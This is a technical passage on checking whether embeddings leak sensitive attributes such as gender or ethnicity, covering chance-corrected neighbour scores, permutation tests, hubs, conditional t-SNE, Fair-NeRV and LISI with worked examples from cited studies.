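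The plain fraction of matching links, which is 1 minus the disagreement rate, lacks only the constant baseline. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows how much this matters. If links are drawn at random among 100 points, the expected fraction that match is 0.50 with two equal groups and 0.96 with groups of 98 and 2. In one real dataset from the paper, 84% of links matched but the assortativity was only 0.02. *ASEHybrid* (2026) uses assortativity instead of the plain fraction for the same reason.

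Platonov and colleagues call assortativity "adjusted homophily" and recommend it over the other measures they studied, although it lacks minimal agreement and they prove that it is monotone only above a threshold, always below 0.5. Differentiating the formula shows that monotonicity always holds with two groups, but it can fail with three. Suppose a graph has 9,000 links within a large majority, 400 from the majority to each of two minorities, and 50 within each minority. The assortativity is 0.17. Adding 100 links between the two minorities raises it to 0.21, even though every new link joins different groups. An auditor may not mind this, because the new links show that people outside the majority are near one another.

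Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed a measure that meets all the requirements, which they call unbiased homophily. For two groups, the version they recommend in practice is

(√(c₁₁c₂₂) − c₁₂) / (√(c₁₁c₂₂) + c₁₂),

where c₁₁ and c₂₂ are the fractions of links within each group and c₁₂ is half the fraction between them. This version misses two of the requirements in the rare case that only one group has internal links. They also proved that no measure can meet all the requirements on a graph with one-way links. Lists of nearest neighbours are one-way, so an auditor who wants the full set of guarantees has to make the links two-way first.

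Researchers still disagree about whether assortativity is comparable across group sizes. Platonov and colleagues consider it comparable, but *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a review, calls it "severely biased by group size imbalance". They differ on what should stay constant when a group shrinks. Karimi and Oliveira simulate networks in which people are four times as likely to link to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. With equal groups, the assortativity is 0.60. When the minority is 5% of the population and the preference is unchanged, their formula gives 0.16. Unlike a value of 0, a value of 0.16 means different things at different group sizes.

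Karimi and Oliveira correct for this by dividing each link fraction by the product of the two groups' population shares, which raises the GitHub figure from 0.04 to 0.15. Mironov and Prokhorenkova object that the corrected measure has no constant baseline. Their objection holds for the formula as printed, but not if the divided fractions are rescaled to add up to 1, which is necessary to get the published GitHub value of 0.15. *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (2026) mentions another criticism of assortativity, that it may be inadequate where a few points have very many links and the number of links correlates with the attribute.

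### The permutation test

A score below the chance level could be luck, especially in a small dataset. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the score on the same graph. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as low as the real one. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as low as the true labels, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

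Statisticians use similar tests to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Zhu and Chen (2023), in *A new robust graph for graph-based methods*, study tests that count the links within each sample on a neighbour graph and compare these counts with the counts after the labels are randomly reassigned. An attribute is recoverable exactly when its groups are distributed differently in the embedding, so a small p-value is direct evidence that the attribute can be recovered.

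The test assumes that the data points are independent. A hospital dataset may contain several scans of one patient, and these are likely to be near neighbours with the same sex and ethnicity. Shuffling the labels scan by scan would produce a small p-value even if different patients were thoroughly mixed. The auditor should use one scan per patient, or remove links between scans of the same patient and shuffle the labels by patient.

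Testing many attributes or neighbourhood sizes also produces false alarms. In *Spectral Simplicial Theory for Feature Selection and Applications to Genomics*, Govek, Yamajala and Camara (2018) scored every pixel in a set of handwritten digits and estimated p-values from 5,000 shuffles. They used a standard procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and chose the neighbourhood size at which most pixels passed. An auditor who picks the k with the smallest p-value for a single attribute also needs to repeat that choice for every shuffle.

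With enough links, even a small leak gives a small p-value. If everyone has the same number of links, the corrected score under shuffling has a standard deviation of about 1/√M, where M is the number of links. With 500,000 links this is 0.0014, so a corrected score of 0.01 is seven standard deviations from chance, but with two equal groups that score means only 50.5% of neighbours share the attribute instead of 50%. With 400 links the standard deviation is 0.05, so a corrected score of 0.08 could easily be due to chance, although it is eight times as large. An audit should report the size of the effect as well as the p-value.

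### Scores for each group

An overall score can hide strong clustering in a small group. Take 1,000 people with equally many links, of whom 50 belong to a minority, and suppose half of the minority's neighbours are also in the minority:

| | Share of population | Share of neighbours from own group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Majority | 95% | 97.4% | 1.03 |

The overall disagreement rate is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.026 = 0.05, so 95% of links match. The chance level of disagreement is also low, at 0.095. But minority members are ten times as common among the neighbours of other minority members as in the population, so anyone who knew the attribute of a person's neighbours could identify likely minority members.

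Correcting for chance helps, but different corrections give different results. In this example, assortativity is 0.47, Karimi and Oliveira's version is 0.61 after rescaling, and unbiased homophily is 0.72. An auditor comparing embeddings must use the same measure for all of them.

The same corrected score also has different consequences for groups of different sizes. If two groups have equally many links per person and the corrected score is c, then a group with population share p makes up a share p + c(1 − p) of its own members' neighbours. With c = 0.10, a group that is half the population makes up 55% of its members' neighbours, which is 1.1 times its population share. For a group of 5% the figure is 14.5%, or 2.9 times, and for a group of 1% it is 10.9%, or almost 11 times. In the real GitHub data, assortativity is only 0.04, yet women account for 9.1% of the link ends connected to women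 and 5.3% of all link ends, a ratio of 1.7.

Karimi and Oliveira also describe a network in which both groups strongly favour the minority, each with a tendency of 0.8, and the assortativity is exactly 0. If links are one-way and the minority is 20% of the network, half of everybody's neighbours belong to the minority. A person's group therefore cannot be inferred from the groups of their neighbours, and in this sense an assortativity of 0 is correct. However, minority members appear on other people's lists of neighbours four times as often as majority members do, so their group could be inferred from how often they appear.

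A report should therefore give each group's size, the share of its members' neighbours that come from each group, and how often its members appear on other people's neighbour lists. It should also warn that scores for small groups are uncertain. Fifty people with ten neighbours each produce 500 list entries, but the same people appear repeatedly, so the entries amount to far fewer than 500 independent observations.

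### Choosing k

With a small k, the score reflects only each person's nearest neighbours and is noisy. As k grows, the neighbour lists include more distant people and the score moves towards the chance level. If k is n − 1, everyone is everyone's neighbour and the disagreement rate equals the chance level. Kang and colleagues compute the score for k from 10 to 100 and plot the results, which shows whether a conclusion depends on one value of k.

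The size of the smallest group limits how large k can usefully be. Suppose 20 people form a completely separate cluster and k is 50. Each person has only 19 fellow members, so at least 31 of their 50 neighbours must come from other groups. The group's disagreement rate is therefore at least 0.62, even though its members are very easy to identify.

The same k also covers a wider area in a smaller sample. Heiter and colleagues set k to 50 for the pancreas data but computed the score on a random 5% of the cells, or about 745. Fifty neighbours are 6.7% of that sample, equivalent to about 1,000 neighbours in the full dataset of 14,890 cells. Auditors who compare datasets of different sizes should therefore report k both as a number and as a share of the sample.

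### Distance and scaling

Changing the units of one coordinate can change who is near whom. Suppose the film service multiplied every user's second number by ten. With k = 1, the links would become Ada–Bea, Ada–Dan, Cara–Finn and Cara–Eli. Three of these four links would join users of different genders, compared with two before, so the disagreement rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 even though the data would contain the same information about gender.

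A common remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the influence of units but gives a coordinate of pure noise as much weight as an informative one. Shaham, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Unsupervised Feature Selection by Discarding Nuisance and Correlated Features*, analyse how noise affects a neighbour graph. They form two clusters by putting half the points at 0 and half at r on one coordinate, then add d coordinates of random noise, each with a variance of 0.5. (The paper gives 0.5 as the standard deviation, but its derivation requires it to be the variance.) The squared distance between two points averages d if they are in the same cluster and d + r² if they are in different clusters.

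Both have a standard deviation of √(2d), which grows as noise coordinates are added, while the gap of r² stays the same. With r = 3, the gap is 9, and at d = 40 the standard deviation is 8.9. Shaham and colleagues show that d can be at most on the order of r⁴ if every point's neighbours are to come from its own cluster with high probability. This limit is stricter with more data, because a point from the wrong cluster is more likely to be close by accident. The neighbour score may then approach the chance level, although the first coordinate alone still identifies the cluster.

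The main alternative to straight-line distance is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. If one group lies at (1, 1) and the other at (3, 3), straight-line distance separates them but cosine similarity does not. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a test detects a difference. *On high-dimensional modifications of some graph-based two-sample tests* (2018) describes two examples in which neighbour-based tests performed poorly with one distance measure and excellently with others.

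If a particular system will use the embedding, that system's distance measure and scaling are the natural choice, because they determine whom it will treat as similar. An auditor who does not know how the embedding will be used should try several combinations of distance measure and scaling. A high corrected score is more convincing if the other combinations also give high scores. Near-chance scores from all of them are still only weak evidence that the attribute is absent, because it may be that none gives enough weight to the coordinates that carry information about the attribute.

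### High dimension and hubs

When points have many coordinates, the nearest and farthest can be almost equally far away. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives that for m independent coordinates, the ratio of the standard deviation of the distance between random points to the average distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For standard normal coordinates, this ratio is about 22% with 10 coordinates and less than 3% with 768, a common size for text embeddings. In experiments on 500 artificial points with up to 10,000 coordinates, the contrast between near and far points also faded, so small disturbances could change which point was nearest. The coordinates of real embeddings are usually correlated, which weakens the effect. An auditor can test for this instability by adding a little noise to the embedding and checking whether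 the neighbours and the score stay the same.

High dimension also tends to produce hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains why. In a bell-shaped cloud with many dimensions, two random points are almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to nearly every other point. Many other points, which the paper calls antihubs, are not among the nearest neighbours of any point.

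Salvy and colleagues found hubs in embedding spaces commonly used to evaluate generated images and sounds. Collecting more data does not remove the hubs, because they come from differences in density. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere have no hubs, even in high dimensions.

Hubs give a few people great influence over the score. Zhu and Chen drew two samples of 100 points each and linked every point to its five nearest neighbours. The five best-connected points had an average of 17 links each in 5 dimensions and 50 each in 500 dimensions. At 50 links each, five points take part in up to 250 of the 1,000 links. In 1,000 dimensions, mislabelling the five best-connected points sharply reduced the test's ability to detect a difference between the samples, while mislabelling five random points reduced it much less. In an audit, a few errors in recorded ethnicity could hide a leak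 in the same way if they fell on hubs.

To find hubs, an auditor can count how many lists each person appears on. The average count is always k, and a long tail of high counts indicates hubs. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses the skewness of these counts, a measure of asymmetry that is 0 when the counts are spread symmetrically around the average.

Several methods reduce the influence of hubs. Zhu and Chen penalise high numbers of links when they build the graph, which reduced the average number of links for the five most-linked points from 50 to about 22. *A Robust Framework for Graph-based Two-Sample Tests Using Weights* (2023) keeps the graph and weights its links. Another approach divides the distance between points i and j by √(μᵢμⱼ), where μᵢ is the average distance from point i to its nearest neighbours. This makes points in dense regions look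 farther away. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating the division until all the averages were equal reduced hubs more than any other method they tried, across 17 combinations of dataset and embedding.

However, if a recommendation system uses the original distances, its users will encounter the hubs, so an auditor should report the score on both the original and the corrected graph.

### Combined attributes and continuous attributes

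Checking gender and ethnicity separately can miss a leak of their combination. Suppose one part of an embedding mixes women of group A with men of group B, and another mixes men of group A with women of group B, with equal numbers of each. Every neighbourhood is half women and half group A, so both attributes have a disagreement rate of 0.50, which is exactly chance. If the auditor treats the four combinations as separate labels, the disagreement rate is still 0.50 but the chance level is 0.75, and the corrected score is 0.33. Kang and colleagues score gender and ethnicity as a combined label. With more attributes, the groups quickly become small, so the auditor may have to reduce k, and the number of tests grows.

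Age and income need a different treatment, because comparing labels shows only whether they match. If an auditor sorts people into ten-year bands, neighbours aged 39 and 40 count as a mismatch, just as neighbours aged 39 and 80 do. The 2005 Laplacian score avoids this by using the numbers themselves. With unweighted links, the score equals 1 minus the correlation between the values at the two ends of a link. That correlation is Newman's measure of assortativity for numeric attributes. For the first number in the film table, the score was 0.20, so the correlation is 0.80. Newman reports a correlation of 0.574 between the ages of spouses in 1,141 married couples.

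The correlation can miss patterns that age bands reveal. Suppose one half of an embedding contains only people aged 50 and the other half contains an even mix of 20- and 80-year-olds. The average age is 50 in both halves, so the correlation across links is 0 and the 2005 score is at its chance level of about 1. With the three ages as labels, the disagreement rate is 0.25 against a chance level of about 0.63, which gives a corrected score of 0.60. Computing both versions takes little extra work and covers both kinds of pattern.

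## Experiments that used neighbour scores to check attribute removal

Researchers have used neighbour scores mainly to check whether a method has removed a label from an embedding or from a drawing of one. If the removal works, the Laplacian score for that label should rise towards its chance level. Kang and colleagues tested their method, conditional t-SNE, this way. Later experiments showed that the score can rise while the drawing becomes misleading.

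### How conditional t-SNE discounts a label

Ordinary t-SNE is a widely used method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It gives each pair of points a similarity p in the original data, which is high for near neighbours and almost zero for distant points. It also gives each pair a similarity q in the drawing, proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between the two points there. It then moves the points in the drawing to make the q values match the p values as closely as possible. If people of the same gender have similar records, their points end up close together in the drawing.

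Conditional t-SNE multiplies q by a factor α if the two points share the label and by a smaller factor β if they don't, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It matches these adjusted values to p. The analyst chooses β, and α follows from

α(1 − C) + βC = 1,

where C is the fraction of all pairs with different labels, which is the chance level of the previous section.

With 500 women, 500 men and β = 0.01, α is 1.99, or about 199 times β. If a mixed-gender pair and a same-gender pair are equally similar in the data, and the mixed pair is one unit apart in the drawing, a perfect match would put the same-gender pair almost 20 units apart. The drawing no longer has to place people of the same gender close together to reflect their similarity, so it can show other patterns.

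Kang and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1, where 1 gives ordinary t-SNE, and recommend a small value. The numerical match was best at 0.2, but the clusters were clearest at 0.01.

### Tests on artificial data, census records and research papers

The first test used 1,000 artificial points with ten coordinates. The first four coordinates divide the points into five clusters, the next two divide them independently into four clusters, and the last four contain only noise. Ordinary t-SNE showed the five clusters. When the method discounted the five-cluster label, the four clusters from the next two coordinates appeared instead. When it discounted the combination of both labels, no visible structure remained.

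The scores agreed with the drawings. For k from 10 to 100, the five-cluster label scored higher when the method discounted it, alone or in combination, than in the ordinary drawing. Its score stayed low when the method discounted only the four-cluster label, so the rise was specific to the label that the analyst had named.

For the second test, Kang and colleagues used the sample of 1,000 people from the UCI Adult census data. Each record gave a person's age, education, working hours, ethnicity and gender, and whether their income exceeded $50,000. Ordinary t-SNE grouped people by the combination of gender, ethnicity and income. Discounting gender produced four clusters that each contained both women and men, and raised the score for gender. Discounting ethnicity worked in the same way. Discounting both left two clusters, which corresponded to income.

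Gender and ethnicity were two of the six input columns, so this test is more like deleting a column than removing an attribute that many proxies jointly reveal. Kang and colleagues report that a simple linear method also removed gender easily from these records, because gender was unrelated to ethnicity and income.

Discounting ethnicity made gender clearer, giving it a lower score than in the ordinary drawing. This is probably because the ordinary drawing split people by three attributes at once, which left some clusters very small. With k as high as 100, people in a small cluster have many neighbours from other clusters, often of the other gender. Merging the ethnic groups makes the clusters large enough for all of a person's neighbours to come from their own cluster. Because suppressing one sensitive attribute can expose another, an auditor should recompute the score for every sensitive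 attribute after each removal.

The third test used computer science papers from 20 publication venues in four research areas. Kang and colleagues built a network linking papers to their authors, topics and venues, then computed a 64-dimensional embedding of it. Ordinary t-SNE grouped the papers by research area. Discounting the area raised the area's score and revealed clusters for topics such as privacy and computer vision, whose papers ordinary t-SNE had scattered across the plot.

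They also drew an embedding of 500,000 Facebook users in the United States, computed only from the pages and groups that people followed. Ordinary t-SNE grouped the users by region. After discounting region, they found a cluster of users interested in horse riding. A cluster of users interested in Indian culture was visible in both drawings and stood out more in the second. This interest could be a proxy for ethnicity, so here too removing one attribute may have drawn attention to another. They did not compute scores for this dataset.

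The comparison with other methods gave an early sign that a method must preserve other structure in the data as well as remove the unwanted label. Kang and colleagues trained an adversarial autoencoder, a neural network that learns an embedding while a second network tries to predict the unwanted label from it. On the artificial data, it removed the five-cluster label, but the other four clusters also disappeared from the drawing. The method would have appeared successful if judged only by a score for the five-cluster label.

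### A higher score with the wrong picture

Heiter and colleagues found that conditional t-SNE can fail in a similar way. They made 1,500 artificial points with two independent labels, shown in their figures as colour and shape. There were 600 blue and 900 orange points, and each was a circle, a triangle or a square. Ordinary t-SNE showed a separate cluster for each of the six combinations. Every point had the same colour as its 30 nearest neighbours, so the score for colour was 0.

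They then set the method to discount colour. The correct result would be three clusters, one for each shape, with blue and orange mixed in each. Conditional t-SNE did mix the colours, and the colour score rose, but it put circles of one colour on top of triangles of the other. The shape score also rose, although they had not set the method to discount shape. They had chosen β to give the highest colour score, which did not prevent the incorrect overlap of shapes.

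The error arises because t-SNE saves time by pulling each point only towards its nearest neighbours in the original data, here 90. All six clusters had more than 90 members, so these neighbours all had the same colour as the point. They therefore gave no information about which orange cluster was most similar to the blue circles. Discounting colour weakened the repulsion between blue and orange points, and the clusters drifted together by accident.

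Two obvious fixes did not work. Using all pairs instead of the nearest 90 neighbours barely changed the drawing, because the similarities between differently coloured points were too small to matter. Making each neighbourhood much larger brought the right clusters together, but the drawing lost its fine detail and showed two clusters instead of three.

Heiter and colleagues' revised method searches for each point's neighbours twice, once among points with the same label and once among points with different labels. It then raises the point's similarity to its differently labelled neighbours in the original data before computing the embedding. On the artificial points, the method produced the three correct clusters, and the colour score reached its chance level, 0.48 for groups of 600 and 900.

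### Measuring what a drawing keeps

Scattering the points of a drawing at random brings the removal score to chance level for every attribute. This hides gender and ethnicity, but it also destroys all the other information in the drawing. A report that an attribute has disappeared is therefore informative only together with a measure of what the method kept.

Heiter and colleagues used a measure called neighbourhood preservation. It starts from Q, the average fraction of a point's k neighbours in the drawing that are also among its k neighbours in the original data. Random placement gives an average Q of k/(n − 1), so they rescale it:

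R = ((n − 1)Q − k) / (n − 1 − k).

R is 1 if every neighbourhood is unchanged and about 0 if the drawing is random.

The plain version of R would penalise a method for removing gender. If a woman has mostly female neighbours in the data, a drawing that mixes the genders has to replace some of them. Heiter and colleagues therefore compare neighbours separately by gender. If 30 of her 50 neighbours in the drawing are women and 20 are men, they are compared with the 30 nearest women and the 20 nearest men in the data. The adjusted measure shows whether the method chose the right women and the right men.

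One experiment used the pancreas cells from the previous section. Cells processed with the same technology tended to look alike for non-biological reasons. The technology serves as the sensitive attribute, and the 13 cell types are the information a biologist wants to keep.

Both methods raised the technology score, but the score levelled off below the chance level of 0.61 at their strongest settings. Neighbourhood preservation fell from 0.44 with ordinary t-SNE to 0.30 with conditional t-SNE and 0.24 with the revised method. In a sample of about 745 cells with k = 50, the average cell therefore kept about 24, 17 and 15 of its 50 neighbours, respectively.

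The original method did better than the revision by this measure but worse on the scores for cell type, because it put many cells of different types next to each other and the revision did so less. A single measure of what remains can therefore also mislead, and it helps to score the labels that users of the embedding will need.

The original method did not fail as badly here as on the artificial points because some cells had many neighbours from other technologies. Among cells processed with CelSeq, an average of 68 of the nearest 150 neighbours came from another technology. For cells processed with Fluidigm C1, the average was 10 and the median was 0. The method placed these cells almost at random, mixing one type of hormone-producing cell with another. An overall score can hide such a failure in one group, just as it can hide clustering in a small minority.

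In a second biological dataset, which had 33,506 immune cells in ten batches, the revised method preserved neighbourhoods better than the original at similar levels of batch mixing. Which method did better depended on the dataset, the setting of β and how the remaining attribute information was measured. Heiter and colleagues plot attribute removal against neighbourhood preservation over a range of settings, which gives a fairer comparison than a single score for each method.

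### Fair-NeRV: building the neighbour check into the method

Peltonen and colleagues noted that conditional t-SNE can serve as a fairness method if the analyst supplies a sensitive attribute as the label to discount. They also designed a dedicated method, the Fair Neighbor Retrieval Visualizer, or Fair-NeRV. It applies the neighbour-based estimate from the first section to each person in the drawing, which gives a set of shares such as 90% women and 10% men. If these shares vary with people's own attribute values, position in the drawing reveals the attribute.

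Peltonen and colleagues explain that making neighbours disagree as often as possible is the wrong target, because it would surround each person with members of other groups, whatever the sizes of the groups. If women stood on the white squares of a chessboard and men on the black ones, and each person's neighbours were the people on squares sharing an edge with theirs, the disagreement rate would be 1. Anyone could still identify a person's gender by looking at the neighbours and guessing the opposite. A Laplacian score far above the chance level therefore indicates a leak, just as one far below it does.

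Fair-NeRV instead sets a target for the mix of groups among each person's neighbours. The target share for the person's own group is 1 − ω, where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The other groups' target shares add up to ω and are proportional to their sizes. If three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, then for someone in the largest group, ω = 0.5 gives a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same as the population. With ω = 0.6, the target is 40%, 36% and 24%.

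The fairness cost measures how far each person's neighbours depart from the target. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and takes a weighted average of the divergence in both directions. One direction mainly penalises groups missing from a neighbourhood, and the other mainly penalises overrepresented groups. If the target is half women and half men, a woman whose neighbours are 90% or 10% women adds 0.51 in the first direction. She adds 0.02 if her neighbours are 60% women and zero if they are 50% women.

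The method uses the same ω for everybody, which is a weakness when groups differ in size. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, ω = 0.8 sets the right target for minority members, who should have 20% of their neighbours from their own group. But it also sets a target of 80% minority neighbours for majority members, which no drawing could achieve for all of them. A single ω can match the population mix for every group only when the groups are equal in size. In the experiments, an automatic search chose ω and the other settings for each dataset.

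Fair-NeRV minimises a weighted sum of the fairness loss and a second loss that penalises failure to preserve neighbourhoods. The second loss can give less weight to errors that help mix the groups, such as dropping a neighbour from the person's own group or adding a false one from another.

#### Results

Peltonen and colleagues evaluated the drawings by finding what they call a fair inspection scale, the smallest k at or above which predictions of the attribute stay close to random guessing. They looked for the smallest k because every neighbour score approaches chance as k grows. For each k, they predicted the attribute from each attribute value's share of the neighbours and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

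Their tolerance was 1% of the distance between random guessing and perfect prediction. If everyone appears on the same number of neighbour lists, this tolerance is equivalent to a corrected neighbour score between −0.01 and 0.01.

To measure what remained, they divided the original data into clusters without using the sensitive attribute, and tested how well neighbours in the drawing predicted a person's cluster at that k. The real datasets had six clusters, so random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.17. The test sets contained 500 points, or 384 for the diabetes data. The table gives the smallest fair k, with the F1 score for clusters in brackets:

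| Dataset and sensitive attribute | t-SNE | Conditional t-SNE | Fair-NeRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, three groups | 388 (0.39) | 163 (0.97) | 26 (1.00) |
| Census records, gender | 347 (0.23) | 153 (0.38) | 17 (0.78) |
| US communities, over 6% African American | 474 (0.17) | 425 (0.17) | 28 (0.56) |
| German credit records, age | 361 (0.21) | 210 (0.23) | 28 (0.66) |
| Law school records, race | 122 (0.47) | 135 (0.44) | 10 (0.83) |
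| Diabetes data, body-mass category | 310 (0.20) | 92 (0.33) | 14 (0.70) |

In the census records, neighbours in the t-SNE drawing revealed gender until the number of neighbours, k, reached 347, more than two thirds of the test set. With Fair-NeRV, they stopped revealing it at k = 17. Conditional t-SNE usually fell between the two, but on the law school records it did slightly worse than ordinary t-SNE, so discounting a label does not guarantee that neighbours stop revealing it.

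When Peltonen and colleagues removed the fairness cost and kept the rest of the method, the smallest fair k for the census records rose to 241, so the improvement came mainly from the fairness cost. They also ran an existing linear method for fair dimensionality reduction on four of the datasets, and it needed between 112 and 140 neighbours.

Small differences in the corrected score between values of k mean little, because with 500 people and 17 neighbours each, chance alone typically moves the score by slightly more than 0.01. The gap between k = 17 and k = 347 is large enough to matter.

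The evaluation favours Fair-NeRV in that it measures the success of neighbour-based predictions, which the method is designed to minimise. Fair-NeRV also uses the test points' sensitive attributes to arrange them. Peltonen and colleagues note that the test could use other kinds of predictor instead of nearest neighbours, but they leave this to future work.

### A neighbour measure alongside trained classifiers

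Gitiaux and Rangwala used both kinds of check on the same embeddings. Their method, Fairness by Binary Compression, turns each person's record into a short string of ones and zeros. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the record from this code and the person's sensitive attribute, so any information about the attribute in the code is redundant. Training penalises the amount of information in the code, with a weight of β, which favours codes that leave out redundant information.

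The argument can be written in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable tells about another. With X for the record, Z for the code and S for the attribute,

I(Z, S) = I(Z, X) − I(X, {Z, S}) + I(X, S).

The last term doesn't depend on the code. So if the code contains less information about the record, but the code and attribute together still allow a good reconstruction, the code must contain less information about the attribute.

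For the census records, Gitiaux and Rangwala compared t-SNE drawings of the codes with no compression (β = 0) and with compression (β = 0.35). Without compression, a cluster of women lay apart from the men. They measured this separation by dividing the average distance from each woman to her ten nearest men by the average distance between all individuals. A higher ratio means that women are farther from men. The ratio fell by 30% with compression, while the corresponding ratio for income, which a user of the codes might want to predict, fell by only 8%.

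These percentages are harder to interpret than a Laplacian score reported with its chance level. Suppose the measure fell from 0.50 to 0.35. Compression would have removed almost all of the separation if shuffling the genders gave 0.33, but most of it would remain if shuffling gave 0.10. The shuffled value depends on group sizes, and gender and income divide the census records differently, so the 30% and the 8% are not strictly comparable. The measure also covers only how far women are from men, so it would not detect men clustering away from women.

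Gitiaux and Rangwala also trained classifiers, which they call auditors, to predict the sensitive attribute from the codes. They used the census records, criminal justice and health records, and artificial images. The auditors became less accurate as compression increased, so both kinds of check showed the same direction of change. In the census and criminal justice data, accuracy varied more between codes with the same amount of information, which they attribute to small test sets of 3,256 and 617 people.

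The experiment does not show how closely the two checks agree. For the census records, the auditors had to identify one of ten combinations of gender and race, while the distance measure covered only gender. The auditors' results are given as curves over many levels of compression, with no separate accuracy for gender to compare with the 30% fall.

### Scores on drawings and scores on the full embedding

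Most of these experiments computed the neighbour score from the points' coordinates in a two-dimensional drawing of the embedding. This suits questions about the drawing, such as whether an analyst would see people grouped by ethnicity, but it doesn't show whether the embedding itself reveals ethnicity.

Conditional t-SNE and Fair-NeRV change only the positions of the points in the drawing. After Kang and colleagues discounted gender in the census records, the drawing mixed women and men, but the data still had a column for gender. Publishing such a drawing would not protect anyone if a company also gave its partners the original embedding.

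An ordinary two-dimensional drawing can also miss an attribute by accident, because two coordinates can rarely preserve all the distances between points that have 64 or 128. In Kang and colleagues' artificial data, the fifth and sixth coordinates define four clusters, but the t-SNE drawing did not show them as coherent groups because five larger clusters dominated it. If the four clusters were ethnic groups, a reader of the drawing might overlook them, even though anyone with the full data could find them using those two coordinates.

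In the pancreas data, even ordinary t-SNE kept only about 24 of the average cell's 50 neighbours. A neighbour score computed from the t-SNE plot therefore depends largely on pairs of cells that are not near neighbours in the original data.

A drawing that separates the groups is stronger evidence about the embedding than one that mixes them. Ordinary t-SNE never receives the sensitive attribute, so if its drawing separates the groups by more than chance, the information must have come from the embedding. If the groups are mixed, the embedding may lack the information, or the drawing may have lost it. Separation is harder to interpret when the method receives the labels, as conditional t-SNE and Fair-NeRV do, because the pattern could come from the labels themselves, like the chessboard of women and men.

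The neighbour score can be computed on the full embedding, since it works with any number of coordinates. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds labels for ethnicity and sex to a collection of face photographs, predicts both attributes from nearest neighbours in the full 128-coordinate embedding before drawing it with t-SNE. After blurred and partly hidden faces were excluded, the nearest neighbours gave the correct label for the large majority of images. The paper takes this as a sign that the labels are coherent. For an auditor, the same result means that ethnicity and sex can be recovered from the face embedding.

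### Judging coloured plots by eye

Many papers use no neighbour score and rely instead on whether the colours look mixed in a t-SNE plot of the embedding, with points coloured by the sensitive attribute. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025), on detecting faked videos, takes mixed demographic groups in such a plot as a sign of a fairer representation. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) ranks three methods by how well the colours mix within each class.

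Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, draw the stronger conclusion that "the embeddings are learned independently of the sensitive attribute". Their method adds a penalty to training when a model's predictions are distributed differently for different groups. On the census records, it reduced the gender gap in positive predictions from 16.5 to 2.4 percentage points. They based their conclusion about the embeddings on t-SNE plots of the model's last internal embedding, in which they saw no clear clusters of one colour. The appendix that contains the plots gives no neighbour score or classifier result to support the conclusion.

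Liu and colleagues add that the colours looked even despite large differences in group size, such as one person to 9.2 for race in the census records. Such differences make a judgement by eye less reliable. Among 1,000 people in that ratio, 98 would be in the minority. If minority members made up 25% of one another's neighbours, each would have an average of 2.5 minority neighbours out of ten instead of the 1 expected by chance, a substantial leak. But if everyone had equally many links, the share of links between members of the same group would rise only from 82% to 85% across the whole plot. A reader looking at a few hundred dots of one colour with some dots of another scattered among them could easily miss the difference.

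The impression also depends on how the software draws the points. If it draws the majority's dots last, they can cover the minority's. Peltonen and colleagues draw the largest group first if a dataset has a small minority, and otherwise use transparent dots so that overlapping colours blend. A t-SNE drawing also varies between runs because the method involves randomness, although the overall structure usually stays similar.

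*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides an embedding into a "Fair Space", which the model uses for its predictions, and a "Sensitive Space", which is meant to absorb information about the sensitive attribute. The paper opens with coloured t-SNE plots of both spaces for photographs of celebrities, where the task is to predict whether a person is smiling and the sensitive attribute is gender. An appendix reports how well classifiers could predict gender from the Fair Space. For the smiling task, with embeddings from the image model CLIP, a small neural network predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%.

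On the census records, the same kind of network predicted gender from the Fair Space with a balanced accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 79.1% for a model trained without a fairness method. Shkabrii and colleagues state that their method reduces the dependence on the sensitive attribute without removing the attribute entirely, which the plots alone could not have shown.

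## Other measures of how well labels are mixed

Most alternatives to the Laplacian score come from single-cell biology, which records the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Cells that a laboratory handles together form a batch. Technical differences between batches can make cells cluster by batch instead of by cell type, so biologists use integration methods, which compute embeddings meant to preserve differences between cell types and remove those between batches. The pancreas-cell experiment in the previous section tested this kind of integration. As with a sensitive attribute, the question is whether one can still recover a cell's batch from the embedding.

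The measures can disagree even on very simple data. Suppose 20 people stand at the corners of a long rectangle, five at each corner:

| | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (0, 0) | (84, 0) |
| Group B | (0, 13) | (84, 13) |

Each group forms two distant clusters, and each cluster has a cluster of the other group nearby. With k = 4, each person's neighbours are the other four people in their cluster. The disagreement rate is 0, compared with 0.53 by chance, so a person's group can always be predicted from their neighbours' groups.

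### LISI: the effective number of groups

The local inverse Simpson's index, or LISI, measures how many groups a neighbourhood effectively contains. If pₗ is the share of neighbours who belong to group l, then

LISI = 1 / Σ pₗ².

An even split between two groups gives a LISI of 2, a 90–10 split gives 1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, and a single group gives 1. Everyone in the rectangle has a LISI of 1. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* explains that LISI selects neighbours according to how distances are distributed around each point, rather than using a fixed number.

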